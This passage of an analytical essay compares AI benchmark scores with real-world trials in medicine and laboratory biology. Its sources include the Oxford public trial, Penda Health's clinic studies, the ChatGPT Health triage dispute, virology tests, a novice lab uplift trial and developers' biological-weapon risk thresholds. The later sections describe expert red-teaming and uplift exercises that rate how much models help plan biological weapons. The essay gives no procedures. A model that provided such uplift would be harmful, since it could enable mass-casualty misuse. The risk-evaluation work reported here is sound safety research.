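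Another primary-care comparison, *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), appeared in September and used 150 cases. Its main subject is a specialised system called Doctorina, but it also tested four general models. On an exploratory 100-point scale, the scores were:

| | Choice of tests | Initial treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | 90.3 | 86.6 |
| Doctorina | 89.4 | 83.7 |
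| Kimi | 86.4 | 82.4 |
| GPT | 80.5 | 73.2 |
| Gemini | 72.1 | 62.9 |
| Physicians | 66.9 | 61.2 |

Graders judged 20.7% of the physicians' answers poor or very poor, compared with 4.7% for Opus and 14.0% for Gemini. The general models differed by 18 points on choosing tests and 24 points on treatment. Strong models now score too close to the maximum score on MedQA for differences that large to appear.

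## Testing what happens when patients and clinicians use the model

Suppose the man with the dry cough asks a chatbot for help. A strong model would probably answer the full exam question correctly, but he writes only "I've had a cough for six weeks, what can I take?" He leaves out his blood-pressure tablets because he doesn't know they could matter, so the model has to prompt him for that information. If it then lists lisinopril, asthma and acid reflux as possible causes, he has to work out which one fits and call his doctor instead of buying cough syrup. An exam question doesn't test whether the model gets the missing information from him or whether he acts correctly on its answer.

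Researchers test the whole process by giving a model to one group of people but not to a control group, then comparing their results. They call any improvement over the control group "uplift".

### The Oxford trial

The best-known trial with members of the public is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine being the patient in one of ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best of five responses to each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each case. The scenarios contained irrelevant details, so participants had to decide what to tell the model.

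The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Participants chose a response and named the conditions they had considered, and each group gave 600 answers. The conditions part of an answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition from the doctors' list.

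The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table compares those results with how often each model mentioned a relevant condition in conversations with participants.

| Model | Relevant condition, model alone (%) | Relevant condition, in conversation (%) | Best response, model alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 65.7 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 67.0 | 48.8 |
| Command R+ | 90.8 | 73.2 | 55.5 |

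Participants who used the models did much worse than the models alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group did better, with odds of naming one 1.76 times as high, which implies a rate of at most about 48%. Participants who used the models chose the best response in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group.

### Where the right answer got lost

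On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when working alone and 69% in conversation. Out of 100 cases, the losses were roughly:

- Before the model mentioned a relevant condition: 95 − 69 = 26
- Between the model's mention and the user's final answer: 69 − 34.5, or at least 34

The second figure would be higher still if some users named a relevant condition that the model had not mentioned.

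To investigate the first loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those users added symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

The models also made mistakes. Two participants described symptoms of a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o, and both included a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room. Only one had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, but the symptoms they both reported were enough to call for urgent care.

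The second loss happened partly because users had to choose among the conditions the models suggested, an average of 2.21 per conversation. Of these suggestions, 34.0% were on the doctors' list, compared with 38.7% of the conditions in users' final answers, so users did hardly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

Poor communication explains only some of the wrong choices, since the models working alone chose the best response in 56.3% of cases. If every participant had received and followed the models' advice, the share of correct choices would have risen from about 43% to 56%, and many people would still have gone to the wrong place. For safety, choosing the right response matters more than being able to name the disease.

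### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Bean and colleagues then checked whether MedQA scores could have predicted these results. They found 236 MedQA questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the ten scenarios, such as gallstones or pneumonia, and compared each model's score on the questions for a scenario with its users' results on that scenario. Across the 30 pairs, the two scores were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

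Some topics had very few questions. Tinnitus had six, so one wrong answer changed the score by 17 points. The trial also tested only three models, so it can't show whether people do better with a model that has a higher overall exam score. It does show that a model's good score on gallstone questions doesn't guarantee that it will give useful help to someone with gallstones.

Many benchmark builders use a language model to play the patient because this is much cheaper than recruiting people. In the Oxford study, GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations with the three models. These simulated patients did considerably better than the real participants, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the best response 57.3% of the time.

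Simulated patients also failed to show which scenarios people would find hard. For choosing a response, when simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than another, real people scored only 2 to 3 points higher, depending on the model. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two groups' scores. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the best response either every time or never, whereas real people's choices varied a great deal.

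This is probably because GPT-4o can still identify which symptoms matter when it is instructed to act as if it had no medical knowledge. A builder can still use simulated patients to catch crude faults, such as a model that never asks a question. Before using them to predict results with people, the builder would have to show that they leave out the same details people do.

### Limits of the trial, and newer models

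The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. A newer model might ask better questions or give clearer advice, so the exact percentages are poor evidence about current chatbots.

The participants were also healthy volunteers, paid £2.25 to act out a written case. Someone with a real pain in the side can say where it hurts without rereading a page, and has a stronger reason to keep asking questions. But real patients may be frightened or confused, and they don't have a page that lists their symptoms. They could therefore do better or worse than these volunteers.

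A much larger trial in China uses a similar design and a newer model. The registry entry for Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* lists 6,360 participants and a completion date of July 2025. According to a copy of the entry on the website Syfrah, each participant read one of 48 short cases, guessed the cause and the urgency, and then revised the guess with either DeepSeek or a search engine. Recording a guess beforehand improves on the Oxford design because it shows whether the tool changed a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse.

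Google tested whether different instructions could make the same model more useful in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Barr, 2026). In the study, 802 US adults discussed their health with a chatbot before a medical appointment. Some used a chatbot with minimal instructions. Others used an agent that collected background information, explained what to expect and helped them write a list of questions for the doctor. People benefited more from the agent. Because both ran on the same language model, the model's MedQA score could not have predicted this difference.

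Clinicians' ratings of these conversations did not correlate significantly with participants' own ratings. A benchmark like HealthBench, which scores answers only against physician-written criteria, may therefore miss whether people found the help useful. But the study measured preparation for a visit, so it doesn't show whether the agent would have helped the Oxford participants choose between self-care and an ambulance.

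### Trials with doctors and medical students

Early results for clinicians were disappointing, even though they should find a model easier to use than patients do, since they know which facts matter and can judge the reply. Bean and colleagues cite a 2024 randomised trial by Goh and colleagues as evidence that access to a language model did not improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. They also cite a study in which radiologists who had AI help were no better at reading chest X-rays than those who did not, and both groups did worse than the AI alone.

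In a later trial, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 medical students worked on written cases of diseases such as lupus. Those with a language model identified the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. On a case of a rare disease that inflames blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and 0%.

The students had much more to gain than experienced doctors would have, because none of the control group solved that case. The cases were also written up in advance, so the students did not have to get the facts from a patient. The trial is good evidence that a model can help a beginner with a difficult written case, but it doesn't show what would happen in a busy clinic.

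### The first Penda Health study

The most informative field studies come from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see most patients. Penda built a tool called AI Consult, in which GPT-4o reads the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer has to acknowledge a red alert but can then ignore the advice.

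NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes how this can help. A clinical officer thought that a four-month-old boy with a fever had a cold. She got a yellow alert to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The advice had to arrive while the child was still in the room, and the officer had to act on it, but the model did not need to diagnose the defect.

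*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits to officers who were randomly given or denied access to the tool. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

The study also gives the number needed to treat, which here is the number of visits with the tool for each error avoided. It was 18.1 for diagnosis and 13.9 for treatment. The absolute reduction is one divided by this number:

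- Diagnosis: 1 ÷ 18.1 = 5.5 percentage points, from about 35% of visits to 29%
- Treatment: 1 ÷ 13.9 = 7.2 percentage points, from about 57% of visits to 49%

The benefit depended heavily on how Penda introduced the tool. In the first month, officers often left red alerts unresolved, and treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could be due to chance. Penda then made the tool faster, coached officers and told them how their use of the alerts compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert dropped from 35–40% to 20%, but stayed at about 40% in the control group, where the tool ran without showing its alerts. Penda used GPT-4o throughout, so the model's exam scores can't explain the improvement.

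Three things limit confidence in the size of the effect. The physicians saw only the notes, so a tool that prompts officers to write fuller notes can improve the ratings more than it improves care. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed on whether it contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, selected the physicians and helped write the paper.

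Patients' own reports were less encouraging. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the control group. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients did not respond.

### The randomised trial of patient outcomes

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a second Penda trial, which measured patient outcomes more carefully. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which experts judged case by case. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025.

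Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. NPR reported this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is misleading because the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool. Adjustment was reasonable because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the control group. However, the result is weak evidence of a benefit because it changed direction after adjustment.

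The tool again improved the notes. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits and were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the tool, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each. But there was no significant difference in correct antibiotic use or in new diagnoses of high blood pressure. The trial didn't show that better notes lead to better health, though they may eventually.

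Agweyu and colleagues also examined 1,000 red alerts. Experts rated 91.8% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Much of the good advice therefore could not affect the patient.

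Kucharski describes an analysis of nearly 1,500 visits to Kenyan clinics. Clinicians ignored just over 60% of the AI's suggested changes to their notes, and they were more likely to adopt its harmful suggestions than its beneficial ones. Harmful advice was rare, and 99% of the recommendations followed local guidelines. But a high accuracy score gives too favourable a picture of the model if clinicians are more likely to follow its bad advice than its good advice. Field studies should therefore report how often people follow each kind of advice.

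### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

Even a test designed around patients can mislead if its format prevents the model from responding as it normally would. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for consumers, in January 2026. The following month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52% of emergencies. They tested 60 written cases in 16 versions each, varying details such as the patient's race and whether a relative played down the symptoms.

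The instructions required the model to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question first. A meant staying at home, C meant seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and D meant going to the emergency department now.

The 52% comes from only four of the 60 cases, the ones where D was the sole correct answer. Two described a severe asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Each case had 16 versions, giving 64 answers in total. Of these, 33 were too low, including 28 about asthma. According to Kucharski, a member of OpenAI's health team replied that when the company reran the cases and let the model respond naturally, the model asked for more information in over 80% of the apparent failures.

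Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of format more systematically in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They ran the 60 cases on six models, in the original wording and in a version written as a patient might write it. The model either chose a letter or answered freely, and two language models converted the free answers to letters.

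| Wording and answer format | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases (%) | Under-triage, four emergencies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, letter | 81.8 | 16.7 |
| Original wording, free answer | 80.6 | 35.4 |
| Patient's wording, letter | 84.4 | 20.8 |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 78.7 | 50.0 |

The medical facts were the same in all four versions, but the rate of under-triage ranged from 17% to 50%. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers argued that natural conversation restores the models' performance. They now say that this does not hold in general, because free-form answers to the patient's wording scored worst.

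The free-text answers explain much of the difference. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, see a doctor that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. The graders had to score the main recommendation, so they often recorded this as C. A doctor who reviewed a sample judged such advice safe. The doctor also disputed the answer key's position that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, necessarily needed the emergency department.

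The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails in an emergency. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test the product, so their results don't establish that it is safe. Also, "Go to hospital if your ketones are high" works only if the patient can measure them and follows the advice, and many of the Oxford participants did not use the advice they were given.

Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the press release for the original study, also reports that ChatGPT Health's suicide-crisis alerts appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when users described a specific plan to harm themselves. The disputed choice between lettered and free-text answers would not explain this difference.

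Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend a multi-turn test in which the builder writes the patient's replies in advance. If the model asks the coughing man about his medicines, the scripted reply is "lisinopril, for two months". Every model that asked would get the same facts, because no simulated patient would be improvising the answers. Such a test would show whether a model asks the right questions, but the builder would still need to test the model with real people to find out whether they understand and follow its advice.

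### Whether a benchmark can justify using a model

*Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that researchers should use benchmarks only to find promising models, never to justify using them on patients. It points out that many health AI systems that were accurate on past data have failed in practice, while others with modest benchmark scores have helped patients. It calls for more studies that follow a system in use, and for policies that reward such studies.

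The evidence from Oxford and Nairobi largely supports this. Models that named conditions almost perfectly gave the public no measurable help. GPT-4o, which scored only 32.0% on HealthBench, reduced errors in clinicians' notes when Penda built a suitable tool around it and persuaded them to use it.

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) also argues that benchmark scores don't predict results in use, but attributes this to unstated assumptions rather than poor benchmark design. For example, a test based on complete written cases assumes that users will supply every relevant fact. The test's builder can state this assumption and test it with users. No benchmark can settle certain other assumptions, such as the assumption that better notes lead to healthier patients.

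The strongest objection to requiring trials is that they take too long. The Oxford results appeared 16 months after data collection ended. Penda chose GPT-4o partly because GPT-4.1 and o3 did not yet exist, but both were available by the time the first study came out in July 2025. A drug stays the same after its trial, but a developer may replace a model before the results are published.

Trials of patient outcomes also have to be very large, because serious failures are rare in primary care. For a standard trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of patients needed in each group is approximately:

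7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. To detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.8%, a trial would need about 73,000 patients per group, or 146,000 in total. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the Penda trial, gave NPR a similar figure of about 139,000. At the Penda trial's enrollment rate, reaching that number would take more than three years.

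Delay also has drawbacks. According to Mount Sinai, OpenAI reported that about 40 million people a day were using ChatGPT Health within weeks of its launch. These people will not wait for a trial. Some have no easy access to a doctor, so the relevant comparison for them is with a web search or with doing nothing.

This objection is convincing against requiring a trial of patient outcomes for every new model, but much weaker against testing with users. The Oxford researchers collected their data in eight weeks and paid participants about £2,900 in total. Adding a group of 320 people for a new model would cost about £720 in payments, plus platform fees and staff time. A developer with the budget to train a model can afford to repeat such a test before each major release.

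A hospital can also start by running the tool on real visits without showing anyone its advice, as Penda did with its control group. Clinicians can then check whether the advice would have been safe and timely. If so, the hospital can give the tool to a randomly chosen half of its staff and compare errors, unnecessary tests and the use of alerts. When the developer changes the model, the hospital can repeat the silent test in a few weeks. The larger trial's findings about staff and workflow, such as whether staff read the alerts, will still be useful, but its error rates apply only to the model it tested.

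## Comparing benchmark scores with laboratory work

Suppose a student uses PCR to copy a stretch of DNA but gets no copies. A benchmark question would list the steps as she carried them out, including one in which the mixture cooled only to 75°C, too hot for the primers to attach. A model can use information about how PCR works to find the mistake in that description. The student has only her notes, which record what she thinks she did. If she added a tenth of the right amount of enzyme without noticing, her notes will give the right amount, and a model that reads them will look for the fault elsewhere.

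Bench work also takes manual skill, such as measuring out a millionth of a litre accurately, and noticing small signs of trouble, such as a cloudy liquid that should be clear. Experiments often fail at first, so the student has to change one thing at a time and try again. She also has to decide whether to repeat the reaction, test the enzyme on DNA that copied well last week, or order new primers. A written question usually removes this decision because it involves one failure with one cause.

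### Questions about faulty protocols

ProtocolQA, a section of LAB-Bench, uses published protocols (written procedures for experiments) in which the question writers have changed or left out a step. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, the model must use the result to work out which step to correct or add, choosing from a list of options. With 82 questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 9 points.

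In ProtocolQA2, the LABBench2 version, Laurent and colleagues removed the answer options and used longer, more complex protocols. Some questions require the model to find the error in the published document itself, such as a PDF. *LabCompiler* (2026) describes a benchmark in which the model must repair the protocol without changing the correct steps. Its planted errors include changing an incubation temperature from 37°C to 4°C and deleting a step on which a later one depends. Checking the steps that were already correct is useful because a model that rewrites the whole procedure may introduce new errors while fixing the original one.

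*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) objects that ProtocolQA2's question writers may not plant the errors that occur in practice. Its own tasks, about 149 of them, come from changes that scientists made to published protocols during real experiments. These tasks are more realistic, but they cover only problems that a scientist noticed and wrote down, which would exclude the student's missing enzyme.

The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI's attempt to test more hands-on knowledge. Scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 protocols they had used themselves and added three questions to each. They had to substantially alter several steps of any published protocol so that models could not have read the same version online. Twelve other experts with doctorates answered questions to provide a human baseline, and OpenAI set its threshold at the 80th percentile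 of their scores, 36.4%. In August 2025, the best model on the test, o3, was still below that threshold.

That result is more than a year old, and newer models may well have passed the threshold. The latest models' overall LABBench2 scores don't show whether they have, because those scores combine the protocol questions with many other tasks.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and failed experiments in virology, and excludes explicitly hazardous material. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed it with the Center for AI Safety. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it has 279 questions, 172 of which require an image. The images bring the test closer to bench work, where people judge the state of their cells by eye. A model that can't read images takes only the other 107 questions, so its score isn't comparable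 with a score on the full test.

Experts averaged 22.1% on the full test and 21.1% on the text questions. These scores are low partly because multiple-response questions require selecting every correct statement from a list, and one wrong choice normally loses the point. Each expert also answered only an assigned subset, whereas models answer every question, so the expert and model averages cover different mixtures of questions. If the subsets matched each expert's speciality, the comparison favoured the experts, and the models' lead is more impressive.

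The models' lead over virologists is large. In 2025, o3 scored about twice as high as virologists on the text questions, and in September 2026 Anthropic reported 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1 on the full test. But the test does not reliably rank recent models against each other. Anthropic had just updated its testing software, and the update reversed the order of two models. Claude Opus 5 had led Claude Mythos 5 by 59% to 56%, but under the new version Mythos 5 led by 59% to 55%. Both gaps are within the margin of error, which is about 6 points on 279 questions.

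### A trial with 153 beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help beginners do laboratory work. They recruited 153 adults, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without language models. The other 77 could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

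Five separate tasks, all using harmless materials, together imitated the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol, and chose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was completing all three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with models and five without did so. The table gives the success rates, most of which can be calculated from the published differences and ratios.

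| Task | With models (%) | Internet only (%) | Difference in points (95% range) | Ratio (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids with a pipette | 81.8 | 77.6 | +4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 68.8 | 55.3 | +13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 15.6 | 18.4 | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18.2 | 11.8 | +6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
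| Measuring RNA | 10.4 | 6.6 | +3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three central tasks | 5.2 | 6.6 | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The evidence of a benefit is strongest for growing cells. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without, a significant difference. However, Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks, and with five independent tests there is a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) that at least one looks significant by luck. People with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average, with a range of 1 to 11 days. Together, these results suggest that the models helped with this task.

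The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who reaches the fourth step of a task has also completed the first three. A statistical model that accounts for this estimated the probability of a benefit at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

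### What the trial can exclude

The trial excludes a very large gain in the share of beginners who complete the central tasks, because the 95% range for the gain ends at 7 percentage points. When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they assumed that models would raise this share from 18.8% to 40.4%, a gain of about 22 points. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted a rise from 12% to 27%, a gain of about 15 points.

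As ratios, though, the same predictions are success rates 2.1 and 2.3 times as high, both within the trial's range, which extends to 2.62. Too few people succeeded in either group for the trial to distinguish a doubling from no effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if models had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have detected it only 36% of the time. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 320 people per group, four times as many as the trial had, according to the sample-size formula in the previous section.

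After the trial, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks to get a more precise estimate. This analysis suggests that models make success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is a modest benefit, but the analysis was not planned in advance.

A university teaching students to grow cells would care mostly about the absolute gain, and could reasonably conclude that these models can't replace an instructor. Someone assessing the risk of misuse might worry more about the relative gain, because doubling a small success rate would matter a great deal if many people attempted something dangerous.

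### Why high scores did not help more

Hong and colleagues chose the three developers because their models did best on ProtocolQA, the Virology Capabilities Test and questions about molecular cloning. The trial therefore tests fairly directly whether above-expert scores on such questions lead to more success in the laboratory. It can't show whether a model with a higher score helps more than one with a lower score, because participants could switch between models.

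In the chat records, the models' usefulness appeared to depend on the task. Participants obtained step-by-step instructions they could follow for growing cells, but when they asked about assembling DNA, the models often supplied wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the others, but were no quicker to submit a correct one.

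Other difficulties came from the participants and the laboratory work. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, probably because a video can show how healthy cells look and how to keep them free of bacteria. In the group with models, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, so the models could not assess how their cells looked. People who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells.

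Benchmark questions also come from experts, who know which details to include. A beginner may leave out an important detail, as many participants in the Oxford trial did, and may not recognise a wrong answer. Anthropic's testers noticed the same problem more than a year later with Claude Mythos 5.1. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others included them in their plans.

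### Experiments that models helped to plan

Trained researchers have had more success with AI systems. Hong and colleagues mention three examples from 2025 and 2026. The Virtual Lab, a team of AI agents, designed new nanobodies (small proteins derived from antibodies) against the virus that causes COVID-19. Google's AI co-scientist proposes research hypotheses, and CRISPR-GPT plans gene-editing experiments. In each case, people set the research goal and did the laboratory work, while the systems helped with design and planning. Written questions can test design and planning much better than they can test handling cells.

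These examples are consistent with the trial, because experienced researchers can reject bad suggestions and already have the manual skills. They show that a model can be valuable in a laboratory without helping beginners much. How valuable is harder to tell, because people do part of the work. If a system proposes 100 molecules, a chemist picks ten to test and one of them works, the chemist's choice may have mattered as much as the proposals.

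In a fairer test, the system and a group of scientists would each submit 20 proposals, and a laboratory would test all 40 without knowing where each came from. The researchers should also report how many proposals failed and how often a person had to correct the system's plan. Otherwise, one published success could follow dozens of unreported failures.

### How developers use scores to judge risk

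Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about each new model, use two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known types of weapon. It reaches the higher threshold if it could replace the scarce experts that a well-resourced team would need to develop a new type of weapon.

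Benchmark scores matter most for the lower threshold. Anthropic considers a score on the Virology Capabilities Test notable if it reaches the expert average of 22.1%, which Claude Mythos 5.1 far exceeded. The model also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two longer virology tasks, both above the mark of 0.80. Anthropic concluded that the model may have crossed the lower threshold and decided to treat it as if it had.

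The Virology Capabilities Test now contributes little to this decision. Models exceeded the expert average in 2025, so each new model does too, although a score of 58% still leaves much room for improvement. Anthropic also plans to stop using an automated test of DNA design, because the test's program may reject designs that would work and accept some that would not.

Treating a model as dangerous affects how it is released. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same model, but Fable has strong biology safeguards and is available to everyone. Organisations doing biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

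For the higher threshold, Anthropic relies mainly on the judgement of experts who try to use the model for harmful purposes under controlled conditions. They rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple search) to 4 (rare insights on the level of a world-leading expert). The biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median rating of 2, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemists rated it about as helpful as a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. With so few chemists, one person's opinion has a large effect.

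Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 was below the higher threshold because it had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and tended to make mistakes that take expertise to catch. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion about that model. It differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of these weaknesses.

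### Uplift exercises without a laboratory

Developers' uplift tests have mostly involved planning rather than bench work. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic once gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without Claude. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans. The trial measured whether Claude improved a written plan, not whether anyone could carry it out.

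Anthropic tried a harmless version with Mythos 5.1. Five biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert on language models, and each team had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Their plans scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell which plans were by specialists, and the best plan by a non-specialist beat one of the specialists' plans on every measure. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the model largely made up for the missing expertise. The evidence is weak because there were only five teams and none worked without the model, so the non-specialists might have written good plans anyway.

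The tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 had more participants. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants believed they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its ideas were.

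Estimates and beliefs like these can't replace a control group. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, people without models became more convinced over time that models would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced. The estimate of 15 days may still help compare one model with the next if the tasks and graders are similar.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably remains below the higher threshold, but asks what result would have put it above. Unless a developer specifies this in advance, it can judge each modest improvement too small to matter. Mowshowitz also doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened, for example if someone found a way around the models' usual failures. This worry is reasonable because the decision depends on weaknesses that Anthropic observed in particular exercises. Better instructions, or a second model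 that checks the first one's ideas, might remove some of those weaknesses without new training.

### Do high scores overstate the danger?

On one reading of this evidence, a beginner could do less with a model than its high scores suggest. Models had already outscored virologists on written questions when the trial took place, yet the people who used them were no more likely to complete the central tasks. If beginners are held back mainly by a lack of manual skill or an inability to spot bad suggestions, higher written scores will not help them much.

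Alternatively, the trial may understate the danger because it mostly tested older models. Participants got access to GPT-5 only about two weeks before the end, and to Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last week. They had four hours of training in using a language model, and most of them had eight weeks to learn techniques that students usually learn from an instructor. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. They point to newer biology systems, such as Biomni Lab, that make far fewer errors in analysing DNA sequences.

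The reasons for the failures help to decide between these readings. Some attempts failed partly because a model supplied a wrong DNA sequence, which a better model could prevent. Others failed because careless handling let bacteria into the cells, and a more accurate written answer would probably have made little difference. The trial's overall result is therefore likely to be out of date for the design stages but to stay valid longer for the manual ones.

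Repeating the trial with current models and the same harmless tasks would test this. If more participants with models requested the right materials and assembled the DNA correctly, the 2025 result would understate how much current models help beginners. If they requested the right materials but still failed to assemble the DNA, practical skill would be the main obstacle. Comparing these intermediate steps would be more informative than another count of the few people who finish everything.

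Until such results are available, Anthropic is treating its models as having crossed the lower threshold, accepting that this restricts some legitimate biology to avoid underestimating a dangerous model.
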